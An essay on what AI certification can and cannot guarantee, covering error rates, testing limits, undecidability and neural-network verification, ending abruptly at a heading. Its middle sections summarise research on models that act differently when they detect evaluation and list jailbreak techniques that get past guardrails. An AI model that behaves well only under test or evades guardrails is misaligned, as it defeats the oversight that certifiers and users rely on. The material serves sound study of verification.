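# Can certification guarantee that an AI system never fails? Proof, robustness and error rates over realistic situations

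## What a certificate says and what infallibility would require

In certification, someone checks a product, system or person against a stated requirement and then issues a statement that others may rely on. Societies license or certify much that could hurt people who cannot check it themselves, from surgeons to chainsaws (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, 2017). Certifiers now examine artificial intelligence (AI) as well. Most current AI comes from machine learning, in which a program learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes a catalogue of criteria that TÜV AUSTRIA, a testing and certification company, has been developing for such systems since 2019.

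An infallible system would never fail in any situation it could meet. Ordinary certificates cover much less. As Charisi and colleagues point out, tools are certified to operate within designated limits and under proper care.

The official definitions are also cautious. Gaia-X, a European data-infrastructure project, reproduces the definitions of the international standard ISO/IEC 17000:2020 in its glossary. Gaia-X's *Certification* defines certification as attestation by a third party. Gaia-X's *Attestation* defines attestation as issuing a statement, based on a decision, that a thing demonstrably fulfils specified requirements, and a note adds that the assurance of fulfilment is not by itself a legal guarantee. In the 2020 wording, the statement "is intended to convey" this assurance, which is weaker than "conveys the assurance" in an older wording that the International Electrotechnical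 Commission (IEC) keeps in its own vocabulary.

### From specification to statement

*Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a US National Research Council report on software in general, states that no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions. A useful claim of dependability therefore specifies the properties the system should have, the assumptions about its surroundings that the claim depends on, and the level of dependability, preferably as a number. Without explicit claims, the report adds, nobody can clearly determine what counts as a failure.

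Suppose a clinic receives 1,000,000 messages a year from its patients, and a model sorts them into urgent and not urgent. Two per cent of them, or 20,000, are urgent. The clinic has no way to judge the model itself, so it hires a certifier.

The certifier needs a specification, a statement of what counts as correct behaviour. Suppose it requires the model to mark a message urgent whenever a clinician who read the message would call it urgent. A failure is one occasion on which the system's behaviour breaks the specification, which here means one urgent message marked not urgent. The opposite mistake, a routine message marked urgent, takes a nurse a few minutes to deal with, and the clinic can set a separate, looser requirement for it. The National Research Council made the same distinction for a rail signal, which might tolerably show a false "stop" once every 10,000 hours but a false "go"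 only once every 100 million hours, because a false "stop" causes a delay and a false "go" may kill someone.

Even a true certificate of infallibility would be only as good as the specification it relied on, because a system can meet a wrong specification and still cause an accident. On an Airbus A320 landing at Warsaw in September 1993, software kept reverse thrust disabled unless both landing gears were under compression, a sign that the aircraft was on the ground. The aircraft aquaplaned for nine seconds before reverse thrust came on, overran the runway and hit an embankment. One pilot died, and two other crew members and 51 passengers were seriously injured. According to the National Research Council, the software met its specification flawlessly. But the specification did not capture the requirement that reverse thrust be disabled only in the air. The clinic's specification has a similar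 gap. A patient having a heart attack may write in about indigestion. A clinician who saw only the message would call it routine, so the model would meet the specification by marking it not urgent.

The certificate also specifies an operating domain, which is the set of conditions for which it holds, but not how often each condition occurs. For the clinic, the domain might be typed messages in English from adult patients. The National Research Council gives the example of an airborne collision-avoidance system that dependably separates two aircraft approaching each other at less than Mach 1. At Mach 2 the alert may come too late, and if a third aircraft is involved, avoiding one could endanger another.

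A certifier can gather evidence by testing the system or by inspecting it. Testing means giving the system inputs and checking its outputs. Inspection means reading the design, the code or the training records, or analysing the program mathematically without running it. Testing exercises the whole system, including the machine it runs on, about which an analysis has to make assumptions, but analysis can cover cases that nobody has run. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini explain in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) that inspectors look for faults, which are defects in the software whether or not it runs, while failures happen only when it runs. An inspector who is confident that faults are rare can therefore infer that failures will be rare, but only indirectly.

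Some certifiers have even less evidence to work with. Jackson (2009), in *A Direct Path to Dependable Software*, complains that government agencies often have to judge complex systems on evidence that the developers followed some process and ran some tests. Jackson cites a radiotherapy machine in Panama that the US Food and Drug Administration had certified. Its poorly engineered software led to fatal overdoses in 2001. Auditors of the most capable AI systems often lack access. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, report that most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly accessible products. They want auditors to see model internals, training processes and governance records. They also propose four levels of assurance, and consider the top two not yet feasible.

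Somebody then has to judge whether the evidence is enough. The National Research Council put the burden of proof on the developer and called software "guilty until proven innocent". The developer writes a dependability case, an argument from the evidence to the claim, and a third party checks it for customers who lack the time or expertise to do so. Jackson says a good case, like a formal proof, is hard to construct but easy to check.

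Most of the people who rely on a certificate will never see the work behind it, which is a good reason for the certificate to state the conditions it depends on. Brundage and colleagues want every audit finding to state its assumptions and to expire automatically when a key assumption stops holding, since an accurate conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks.

### Never, never inside a boundary, or seldom

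The clinic's certifier could make three different claims in that statement. In the table, *x* is a situation (here, a message), *X* is the set of all situations the model could encounter, *D* is the operating domain, *p* gives the probability of each situation, and *e* is a small number.

| Claim | What the certifier writes | Logical form |
|---|---|---|
| Infallibility claim | The model never misses an urgent message. | For all *x* in *X*, no failure |
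| Boundary claim | The model never misses an urgent message that an adult patient typed in English. | For all *x* in *D*, no failure |
| Rate claim | The model misses at most so many messages in a million, given the mix the clinic receives. | Probability of failure, with *x* drawn from *p*, is at most *e* |

The infallibility, boundary and rate claims are refuted by different evidence. A single missed message refutes the infallibility claim. It refutes the boundary claim only if the message lay inside the boundary, so missing a message written in Polish, which is outside it, leaves that claim standing. The rate claim can survive any number of misses, as long as they are rare enough. Wiesbrock (2026) makes this point in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* about an image classifier that mistakes a panda for a gibbon. One such error does not show that the system is defective,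 and the user may well be satisfied if errors occur once in 10,000 cases.

If a hard winter brings ten times as many messages about chest pain, the rate claim may become false even though the model hasn't changed. The change in frequency doesn't affect the boundary claim, which covers every message in the set, however common or rare.

An infallibility claim implies every boundary claim, and a boundary claim implies an error rate of zero when all the messages come from inside the boundary. A low error rate implies neither claim. A model with an error rate of one in a million could still miss one particular patient, who phrases things oddly, every time.

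Many AI models' outputs are also partly random, so the same message can get the right label one time and the wrong label the next. A claim that such a model is infallible has to cover every output it might give to every message, while a claim about its error rate averages over the model's randomness and the variety of messages.

Certifiers can attach a number to a "never" as well, and then it is easy to mistake it for a rate. Rushby and colleagues think this is roughly how the certification of aviation software works, where the requirement is that no catastrophic failure be expected in the entire life of all aircraft of one type. Let *q* be the probability that the software has no dangerous faults at all, and *f* the probability that it fails on a randomly chosen demand (a flight, say) if it does have some. The chance of getting through *n* independent demands without a failure is then

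*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *f*)ⁿ

However large *n* grows, this never drops below *q*. If *q* is 0.99, the chance of a clean record over the whole life of the fleet is at least 99%. Compare a clinic model about which the certifier knows only that it misses one urgent message in 10,000. Over a year's 20,000 urgent messages it will miss two on average, and its chance of a clean year is 0.9999 to the power of 20,000, or about 14%. Being 99% sure that a system never fails is a very different position from being sure that it fails at most 1% of the time. (How anyone could arrive at a trustworthy *q* is another matter. Rushby and colleagues suggest asking certifiers for their estimates, or counting the systems in service that have never failed, and grant that both approaches have weaknesses.)

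Taken literally, a claim that a system never fails would require a specification that defines correct behaviour in every situation. However, the National Research Council observed that actual use includes circumstances for which there may be no specified behaviour. The claim could not be limited to a particular operating domain, and the evidence would have to rule out failure in each situation separately, since one failure is enough to make the claim false. The Council's committee asked for less, saying that a system certified as dependable "need not work perfectly all the time".

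### Averages, worst cases and samples

An error rate has a definite value only for a given probability distribution over situations, which assigns each kind of situation a probability so that the probabilities add up to one. Wiesbrock shows this with a system that tells cats from dogs and gets 95% of cats and 85% of dogs right. Two testers try it on 1,000 pictures each. One picks 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures an accuracy of 94%, while the other picks 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. Both measure correctly, but a customer in Germany would need a different figure, 90.7%, because Germany has about three dogs to every four cats.

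Averages can also hide a group for which the system does not work. Schweighofer and colleagues imagine a model that looks for scratches on painted metal parts, 80% of them blue and 20% red. The model can be 80% accurate on a random sample from production even if it is wrong about every red part. If the tester instead draws equal numbers of each colour, an average of 80% means that the model gets at least 60% of the red parts right. Rate claims are average-case claims, which weight each situation by its probability, while boundary claims are worst-case claims about the situation or group in which the system does worst. A certifier who worries about the red parts can still set a separate rate for them.

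Nobody can list every message a patient might send, with its probability. Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, accept that this holds for any realistic application, and ask the developer to describe a procedure for drawing one random case at a time. For a kitchen knife, they would ask how likely it is to fail to cut a vegetable while someone prepares a meal in a private household in Europe. The answer would probably differ for a commercial kitchen. For the clinic, the developer could give every message that arrives during the year an equal chance of selection. Common and rare kinds of message would then appear in roughly their true proportions, without anyone having to know those proportions beforehand. Nessler and colleagues also strictly require that no information about the test cases reach the training process,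 not even through what the engineers happen to know.

### Ten thousand messages and no misses

The clinic's certifier follows this procedure and draws 10,000 of the 1,000,000 messages at random. Clinicians read them and compare their own judgement with the model's labels. They find no urgent message that the model marked as not urgent.

According to *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), certifiers usually apply a similar test to safety-critical software that acts on demand, requiring it to handle a predetermined number of random demands without failing. Some nuclear applications rely on the same reasoning. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) states that random tests that follow the pattern of actual use can justify a claim about the probability of failure on demand, with a stated confidence.

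At 2%, about 200 of the 10,000 messages will have been urgent, and the model could violate the specification only on those. The other 990,000 messages, about 19,800 of them urgent, went unread.

The certifier can truthfully write "The model missed nothing in the sample", but that is of little use to a patient who writes in tomorrow. The clinic would like to print "The model never misses an urgent message", which is more than the sample can support. The certifier can instead state an upper limit on the miss rate, after working out how low a limit a sample of this size with no misses can justify, at what level of confidence, and whether to state it per message or per urgent message.

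## Why no finite set of checks can rule out every failure

The clinic would still like to print "never", and its certifier could offer to test more messages, read the model's code and carry on for years. There are three separate arguments that no amount of this work would be enough. They concern what a finite record of behaviour can show, what an analysis of code can decide, and whether new situations keep arising that no specification covers. People often treat them as one argument, but they start from different premises and a certifier can get around them in different ways.

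### A finite record fits more than one machine

Suppose the certifier can only send messages to the model and read the labels it returns. After 10,000 correct labels, the model may be the one the clinic hopes for, or it may be one that counts messages, labels the first 10,000 correctly and then marks everything as routine. Both would produce the same test results. The counter needs 14 bits of memory, and a model with a bigger counter could pass a longer test in the same way.

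Edward Moore proved the general result in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), for machines that take one input at a time and respond according to an internal state. For any such machine and any finite experiment on it, there are other machines that would have produced the same results but would behave differently from the original in some further experiment. This holds even if the experimenter has several identical copies of the machine to work on.

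In the better-known version, the computer scientist Dijkstra (1970) wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* that testing serves to reveal bugs, "but never to show their absence". Taken literally, this is too strong, because a function with a finite set of inputs can be tested on all of them. According to *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, an essay on the remark, Dijkstra himself discussed cases where testing does show absence.

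Testing every possible input is rarely practical. A routine that multiplies two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs, and testing them all at a billion pairs a second would take about 585 years. The clinic's messages would take far longer. With 26 letters and a space, there are roughly 10¹⁴³¹ different messages of 1,000 characters, nearly all of them gibberish, and a clinician would have to read each one.

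A machine with memory is harder to test, because its response to an input may depend on everything that came before. A conclusive test still exists if the tester can reset the machine at will and knows that the machine and its specification each have at most *n* internal states. If their behaviour differs at all, it differs on some sequence of at most 2*n* − 1 inputs. The tester can run every sequence of 2*n* − 1 inputs, and if all the outputs match, they will always match. With two possible inputs, this takes 512 sequences for five states, 524,288 for ten, and about 6 × 10²⁹ for fifty.

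Cleverer tests can reduce these numbers, but they can't remove the steep growth in general. A combination lock with a six-digit code needs only a handful of states, yet someone who has tried all but one of the million codes still can't be sure that the lock never opens. Each extra digit adds about one state and multiplies the number of codes to try by ten.

The premises of the finite-observation argument are that the certifier sees only inputs and outputs, that the record is finite, and that nobody knows a usable limit on the machine's memory. It follows that the record cannot exclude a faulty machine, not that the box contains one.

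Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, applies the argument to AI models that behave differently when they are being evaluated. The theorem assumes that the evaluator sees behaviour in only finitely many interactions, that the model's behaviour may depend on a signal correlated with the evaluation, and that there are two possible dispositions (for example, one acceptable and one unacceptable) that produce the same behaviour in every interaction the evaluator sees but different behaviour elsewhere. Under these assumptions, the evaluator cannot tell from any such test which disposition the model has. This conclusion follows almost directly from the third assumption. Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as a conditional limitation, not a universal impossibility result.

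The added signal strongly affects how bad the hidden behaviour can be. In a toy example, an agent has to cross a grid without stepping into lava. All 1,000 test layouts have visible guardrails along the bridge, but in use the guardrails are there only half the time. An agent that takes the safe path when it detects guardrails and a risky shortcut when it doesn't would pass every test and then often take the shortcut in use. Testing more layouts from the same generator would not reveal the problem. Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when a prompt carried an explicit sign of evaluation. Its behaviour changed when the context implied an evaluation without the sign. The experiment shows that a language model's behaviour can depend on such a signal, but it doesn't measure how many models have this property.

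Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on the difference. Let *V* be the largest gap between test and use in the probability of any set of actions, and *I* the information that the model's inputs carry about which of the two it is in. If test and use are equally likely beforehand, then

*V* ≤ √(2*I*)

If a model has no information about whether it is being tested, the gap between its failure rates in testing and in use is zero. But a leak of 0.005 nats (less than a hundredth of a bit) allows a gap of ten percentage points. Testing on a random sample of real messages bounds how often an ordinary hidden fault occurs, though that bound doesn't hold for a model that can recognise the test.

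### Having the code does not settle it

A certifier who can inspect the machine's code might look for the counter. The finite-observation argument then no longer applies, because the code determines what the machine will do on every input, including those nobody has tried. However, it is difficult to work out from the code what the machine will do.

A question about programs is decidable if some procedure answers it correctly, in finite time, for every program. In 1937 Alan Turing showed that no procedure can decide whether a given program ever stops on a given input. Suppose a procedure *D* could. Someone could then write a program *G* that takes the text of a program and uses *D* to find out whether that program stops when given its own text. *G* loops forever if *D* answers yes and stops if *D* answers no. When *G* is given its own text, either answer from *D* is wrong, so *D* cannot exist.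 In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute, meaning every property that some programs have and others lack.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) applies this to certification. In its scenario, an AI assistant writes programs, and a gatekeeper must decide from the code whether each may run. No program may perform a certain forbidden operation, which Pérez-Acle calls opening the safe. The gatekeeper knows this rule and has unlimited time, but must support every verdict with a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a machine can check.

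The proof uses programs of the form "solve this puzzle, then open the safe". Take any program *M* and any input *w*. Write a new program *p* that runs *M* on *w* internally, with no visible effect, and opens the safe if *M* stops. Then *p* breaks the rule exactly when *M* stops on *w*, so a gatekeeper who could sort every *p* correctly could also solve Turing's problem. (Pérez-Acle credits this construction to Alfonseca and colleagues, who used it in 2021 to argue that nobody could reliably contain a superintelligent AI.)

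No procedure can eventually confirm every compliant program, even if it is allowed to run forever on the others. Confirming that *p* is compliant means confirming that *M* never stops, and if *M* does stop, we can confirm that by running it. If such a procedure existed, we could run it alongside *M*, and one of the two would have to finish, which would again solve Turing's problem.

The result is lopsided. If a program opens the safe at step 4,812, the number 4,812 is a certificate of the violation, and anybody can check it by running the program that far. A program that has kept the safe closed for 4,812 steps may open it on the next. Two other rules come out worse:

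| Rule | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes: run the program until it does | No: the next step may open it |
| Publish the same report whichever of two secret memos the program received | No: a report that seems to lack a line may only be slow | No: the next line may differ |
| Eventually answer every customer | No: the answer may still come | No: a finite record covers finitely many customers |

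Pérez-Acle proves that evidence can confirm compliance with a rule about visible behaviour only where a finite record permanently establishes it. Specification writers can use rules of this kind. For example, a short record can establish that a program "publishes a signed attestation before acting", and nothing the program does afterwards can change that.

A program could check each even number from 4 upwards and open a safe it must keep closed if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It will never open the safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was an open problem when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026. The program passed all its tests, which ran for up to a million steps. A control program, built in the same way on the false conjecture that every square is below one million, opened the safe at step 1,001.

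For any given gatekeeper, it is also possible to write a safe program that the gatekeeper will miss. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety under the gatekeeper's rules and opens the safe if it finds one. If the rules are sound, meaning that they never certify an unsafe program, no such certificate exists, so the search never ends and the safe stays shut. The program is therefore safe, but the rules cannot certify it, even though it is only slightly longer than the gatekeeper's checking code. Someone who understands this reasoning can add the program to the list by hand, but the enlarged rules will then miss another safe program.

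Undecidability rules out a certifier that passes every safe program and no unsafe one. A sound certifier, which never passes an unsafe program, is still possible if it rejects some safe ones. In the extreme case, it could reject every program.

### Deadlines and recognisable programs

Real systems have deadlines, which make the question decidable. If the rule covers only the first *T* steps, the gatekeeper can run the program for *T* steps and check whether it breaks the rule. Pérez-Acle shows, however, that no gatekeeper who is always right can be much faster than this on every program. A program can run the gatekeeper's procedure on itself and then do the opposite of the verdict, opening the safe if the verdict is "permitted" and doing nothing otherwise. Either verdict is wrong if it arrives early enough for the program to act on it before the deadline. So a quick check of the code must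 sometimes make a mistake or decline to answer.

The same reasoning also limits what a checker can do for real computers, which have finite memory. A machine with *m* bits of memory has at most 2^*m* different states, and after that many steps it must have repeated itself, so in principle one can find out everything it will ever do. But 300 bits, fewer than 40 characters of text, already allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states. A checker that is always right about machines of this size will need roughly that many steps on some of them, and at least about as much memory as the machines it checks. Randomness does not help with programs that have unlimited memory, because if a randomised procedure gave the right verdict on every program with probability at least two-thirds, a deterministic one could do so with certainty.

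The gatekeeper can succeed if it stops trying to judge every program. Suppose it must admit some programs and may admit a larger set. It then needs a checkable list that includes everything in the first set and nothing outside the second. A trivial example is the list of two-instruction programs that load a number and return it. These are easy to recognise, and none of them opens the safe. The Linux kernel does something similar on a larger scale. Its verifier for small extension programs, known as eBPF programs, admits only those it can prove safe. Another approach, proof-carrying code, requires each program to come with its own checkable proof.

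A list that admits only programs shown to be safe leaves out some safe programs. Pérez-Acle measured how many on small finite machines, where exact answers are available. The crudest list, which admits a machine only if the forbidden operation appears nowhere in it, covered 71.9% of the safe machines with three states but only 47.3% of those with five. Better analysis can reduce the number left out. In another experiment, the sound methods certified 98.2% of all 483,641 valid programs of one to four instructions as safe and never made a mistake.

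Before applying these results to a particular system, the certifier should check that their premises hold: the system can run arbitrary programs with no fixed time limit, the requirement is about behaviour rather than the text of the code, and every verdict needs evidence that a machine can check. The clinic's model does not meet the first premise, because it reads one message of limited length, computes for a limited time and prints a label. The undecidability theorem therefore does not apply to it. The theorem would apply if the clinic replaced the model with an agent that wrote and ran its own software without a time limit.

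### How often the obstacle appears

Pérez-Acle also drew 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions, and found that 1.6% were unsafe. An 8-step test missed none of the unsafe programs with 4 instructions but 30.2% of those with 24. The highest miss rate fell to 2.9% with 16 steps and 0.2% with 32. Tests of 64 steps missed two programs in total, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none.

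The results were different for programs written against the checker. Pérez-Acle built eight gatekeepers and, for each one, programs designed to do the opposite of its verdict, with eight time limits between 8 and 1,024 steps. The gatekeeper that ran each program for the full time was always right, while the seven faster ones were always wrong, including one that ran the program for half the time and one that searched the code for the forbidden operation.

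These figures support Pérez-Acle's conclusion that the obstacle comes from adversaries and is rare among ordinary programs, but "ordinary" here means a random string of at most 24 instructions. The counts also leave out programs whose true status the reference methods could not determine, which may well include some of the hardest cases. For any fixed test length, the misses returned as programs grew longer. Useful software is much longer still, and it is not random. A payroll program, for example, may do something for the first time at the end of the month for innocent reasons. The figures therefore don't show that 128 steps is a safe length for a test or that AI agents write dangerous code 1.6% of the time, and Pérez-Acle claims neither.

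For the rule about secret memos, longer tests did not even remove the errors on random programs. At every test length from 64 steps up, the test wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of the compliant programs, depending on program length. Pérez-Acle traced these errors to programs that publish the same endless sequence at different speeds in the two runs, so one report is ahead of the other wherever the test stops.

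### Situations that nobody specified

Both arguments so far take the specification for granted. Pérez-Acle holds the rules, tools and surroundings fixed, so the theorem does not depend on novelty in the world. Novelty supports a separate argument, which would apply even to a certifier with unlimited time and a perfect method of analysis.

The clinic's specification relies on clinicians' judgement. Suppose a new infection appears whose only early symptom is a loss of smell. In the first weeks, some clinicians would call a message reporting it urgent and others would not, and most would have no good basis for either answer, so there would be no settled correct label to compare with the model's. This differs from the Warsaw landing, where the specification gave a wrong answer. It also differs from an unusual message about a familiar illness, which may be missing from the test set but has a correct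 label that any clinician could supply.

New facts can also change which answer is correct, even when everyone had agreed on it. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, imagines an AI system that helps a pharmaceutical company optimise a protein interaction for a therapy. Given what people know at the time, the work is harmless. Then a pathogen emerges that relies on a closely related interaction, and the same help might now be useful to someone who wants to do harm, although neither the request nor the system's output has changed. Even if a certifier had tested every possible request the year before and found every answer correct, one of those answers would now be wrong.

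In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) uses the lack of a complete specification to try to prove that perfect safety through machine learning is logically impossible. Yao argues that developers use machine learning because they cannot list all the rules for acting well in the world. In Yao's view, making a learned system safe would require a comprehensive set of examples, which developers could not produce without that list.

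The premise is reasonable, but the conclusion doesn't follow. People can often judge examples correctly without being able to state a rule. The clinicians do this all day, and it is logically possible that a learner could generalise correctly from their judgements. Yao's argument does show that nobody could be sure the examples were comprehensive, which is a problem of evidence.

The premise that new situations keep arising is empirical, and it holds in some domains but not others. The rules of chess determine which moves are legal in every possible position, so the specification of a program that checks legality can cover every case. In medicine, new diseases, drugs and ways of describing symptoms do appear. One has to examine a given use of AI to find out how closely it resembles chess in this respect.

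A specification can also close the gap on paper with a default, such as "pass any message about an unfamiliar condition to a nurse", so that every message has a prescribed treatment. The certifier must then check whether the model can recognise an unfamiliar condition and whether the default is a good one. Even in an open domain, the premise doesn't establish how often new kinds of situation occur. They could keep appearing forever and still make up a tiny share of what the system meets.

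### What the strongest claims establish

Some authors draw much more sweeping conclusions. It helps to check whether each argument shows that failures exist, that they are frequent, or only that nobody can rule them out.

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, concludes that whatever guardrails a language model has, some adversarial prompts will evade them. Guardrails are the filters and rules that block unacceptable prompts. The argument is based on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, proved in 1931, which states that any consistent system of mathematical rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Vassilev uses a later version of the theorem by Gregory Chaitin.

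The proof concerns the statement "every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n* bits", where *x* is a prompt the policy deems unacceptable. Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since there are infinitely many unacceptable prompts, the statement must be true of some of them. Suppose a checker could prove it for one. Then a program could search through all possible proofs until it finds one the checker accepts for a statement of this form, and output the prompt *x* in that statement. The program needs a fixed amount of code for the search and about log₂ *n* bits to store *n* (20 bits for a million). For large *n*, this is far shorter than *n* bits, which contradicts the statement the checker proved, so the checker cannot prove the statement for any *x*, although it is true of some.

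This is correct as a theorem about the length of programs, but a guardrail can block a prompt without knowing how short a program could print it. For example, a policy that forbids every prompt containing the word "bomb" covers infinitely many prompts. Chaitin's unprovable truths apply to infinitely many of them, but a one-line filter catches every forbidden prompt. The proof therefore doesn't show that any prompt gets past a guardrail, let alone that many do.

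A more sensible policy about what the user means is much harder to enforce, and for that kind of policy Vassilev's practical evidence is stronger than the theorem. The evidence includes attacks that hide a request in role play, build up to it over several turns, or spell out a key word in pictures made of text characters. Vassilev also cites a large public competition in which prompt attacks on AI agents had a near-perfect success rate. This evidence does help show how often failures happen, at least when someone is attacking. Vassilev notes that the proof doesn't show attackers how to construct an attack, and advises defenders to keep searching for new adversarial prompts and updating their policies.

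Yao's mathematical claims go further than the enumeration argument. One is that the set of safe policies has measure zero. A policy is a complete rule for turning inputs into outputs, and a safe policy causes no harm on any input. Measure zero means that a policy picked at random, from a smooth distribution over all policies, would have zero probability of being safe. But a set of measure zero need not be empty (the whole numbers have measure zero on the number line), and developers don't pick policies at random. A policy outside the safe set may also cause harm only rarely, because one failure in a trillion inputs is enough to exclude it.

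Yao states that the impossibility results still hold when some error is tolerated. The definitions need careful reading, because Yao uses the same symbol for the share of inputs on which a system acts unsafely and for the distance by which someone may alter an input. Allowing a larger distance makes the requirement stricter.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) makes the broadest claim, arguing in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that no algorithm can certify the safe behaviour of a highly expressive general AI "infallibly, completely, and tractably". For systems with unlimited inputs, the argument relies on theorems by Rice and Gödel. Melo and colleagues had proposed in 2025 to avoid those theorems by building only finite systems that are guaranteed to stop. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that one fixed, finite system can in principle be checked,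 though perhaps only with an infeasible amount of computation. However, a system that rewrites itself might turn into any of infinitely many others, and Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem implies that no procedure can confirm every statement that holds in all finite structures. Nor can any algorithm tell in general whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after it next changes itself. Using a second AI as supervisor leaves the same problem, because a supervisor able to audit a general AI would itself be a general AI.

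These results also concern procedures that have to work for every system. They do not show that any particular system is unsafe or give a failure rate. A certifier could insist on examining each new version before it runs, which would replace a single verdict on everything the system might become with a series of separate checks, each possibly requiring a great deal of work. Or the developer could run the system on a machine that has no instruction for the forbidden operation. The machine could still carry out any computation, but its programs could not perform that operation, however they rewrote themselves. Gumbau Mezquita would fairly count this as a sacrifice, since such containment limits what the system may become, but for many certificates the sacrifice is worth making. Containment also protects only against harms that someone has tied to a particular operation, and giving a patient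 bad advice is not such a harm.

Großmann cites many such theorems in support of a pessimistic conclusion, but adds that they are worst-case results and do not make every restricted system or property hard to verify. For neural networks, the difficulty can depend on whether the output keeps returning as input. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that with this loop, networks only four units wide can carry out any computation. Without it, according to the same paper, verifying a network of that width is NP-complete, which means that a procedure can always settle the question, but nobody has found one that is fast in every case.

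## What a proof can guarantee, and where its guarantee ends

NP-completeness describes the worst case, and solvers often do much better. For some neural networks, solvers have proved boundary claims that cover infinitely many inputs.

Many of these networks consist of simple units called rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into 0. Take a toy network with one input *x* that computes

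ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*)

and suppose a certifier wants to prove that the output stays below 1.5 whenever *x* is between −1 and 1. Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so the sum lies between 0 and 2, which isn't good enough. The certifier therefore splits the range. If *x* is 0 or more, the second unit gives 0 and the output is *x*, which is at most 1. If *x* is negative, the first unit gives 0 and the output is −*x*, again at most 1. The two calculations cover every number in the range, including all those nobody will ever try.

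Solvers treat larger networks in much the same way, computing rough bounds and splitting any case whose bounds are too loose. A network with 300 ReLUs could have 2³⁰⁰ cases, so a solver is useful only if it can skip nearly all of them.

### Collision avoidance for unmanned aircraft

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) did this for a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system advises an aircraft to turn left or right, gently or sharply, or reports "clear of conflict", which means the aircraft can stay on course. Its developers had stored the advice in a table of over 2 GB and were exploring replacing it with 45 neural networks that together need less than 3 MB. Each network has 300 ReLUs, takes five numbers (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and gives each of the five possible advisories a score. The system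 chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

One property requires that "clear of conflict" never have the lowest score when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. It covers every input with a distance of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, a bearing within 0.06 radians of dead ahead, nearly opposite headings, and speeds of at least 980 and 960 feet per second.

To look for a violation, the solver writes the network as a system of equations, adds the region's limits and the forbidden outcome as constraints, and searches for numbers that satisfy them all. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear inequalities, by letting some ReLU equations be temporarily false. It repairs them one at a time and splits a ReLU into its two cases only after repairing it five times. Any solution is an input on which the network breaks the rule, and if the solver exhausts every case without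 finding one, no such input exists.

The solver checked every case of the head-on property on all 42 networks concerned, in just under eight hours altogether. It proved another property on 41 networks but ran out of time on the other four, and it never settled one that covered almost the whole input space of a single network. It also found a fault, an input on which a network's advice broke a consistency rule and disagreed with the original table. Simulations had already shown signs of this discrepancy, and Katz and colleagues planned to remove it by retraining. Earlier certification work had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, which could not rule out faults between the tested points.

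### What solvers could prove by 2026

Researchers compare their solvers in an annual competition. In 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, eight teams took part, on 25 sets of problems. The 2026 contest had 13 tools and 30 sets. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report these results for the overall winner, a tool called α,β-CROWN:

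| Networks | Parameters in each | Proved | Refuted | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 1,080 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 200 |
| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 200 |

Each ACAS Xu problem had a time limit of about two minutes, although some had originally taken days to settle. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, also settled all of them. Its developers had built it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

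The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its problems let only a single pixel vary. The transformers are tiny, with two or three layers, but transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs, and the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed this set of problems, had left out the easy ones. (Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. The α,β-CROWN team had also left out problems for which it could find counterexamples, so this set may not expose a tool that proves false things.)

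Today's language models are also transformers, but far bigger. They have far too many possible inputs to try one by one. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that a proof therefore needs a set of inputs with a compact description, such as all strings that fit a certain grammar.

Work at the scale of GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, remains narrow. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) verifies one skill, closing a quotation with the right mark. The proof holds for a stated set of prompts and a specially constructed version of the model, and there is a known counterexample outside that set. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) checks whether GPT-2's next token (a word or piece of a word) stays the same when its input changes very slightly. The method relies on a safety factor, which the researchers raised until no wrong confirmations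 remained among 450 checks, so its results are good evidence but not proof.

### Certified robustness

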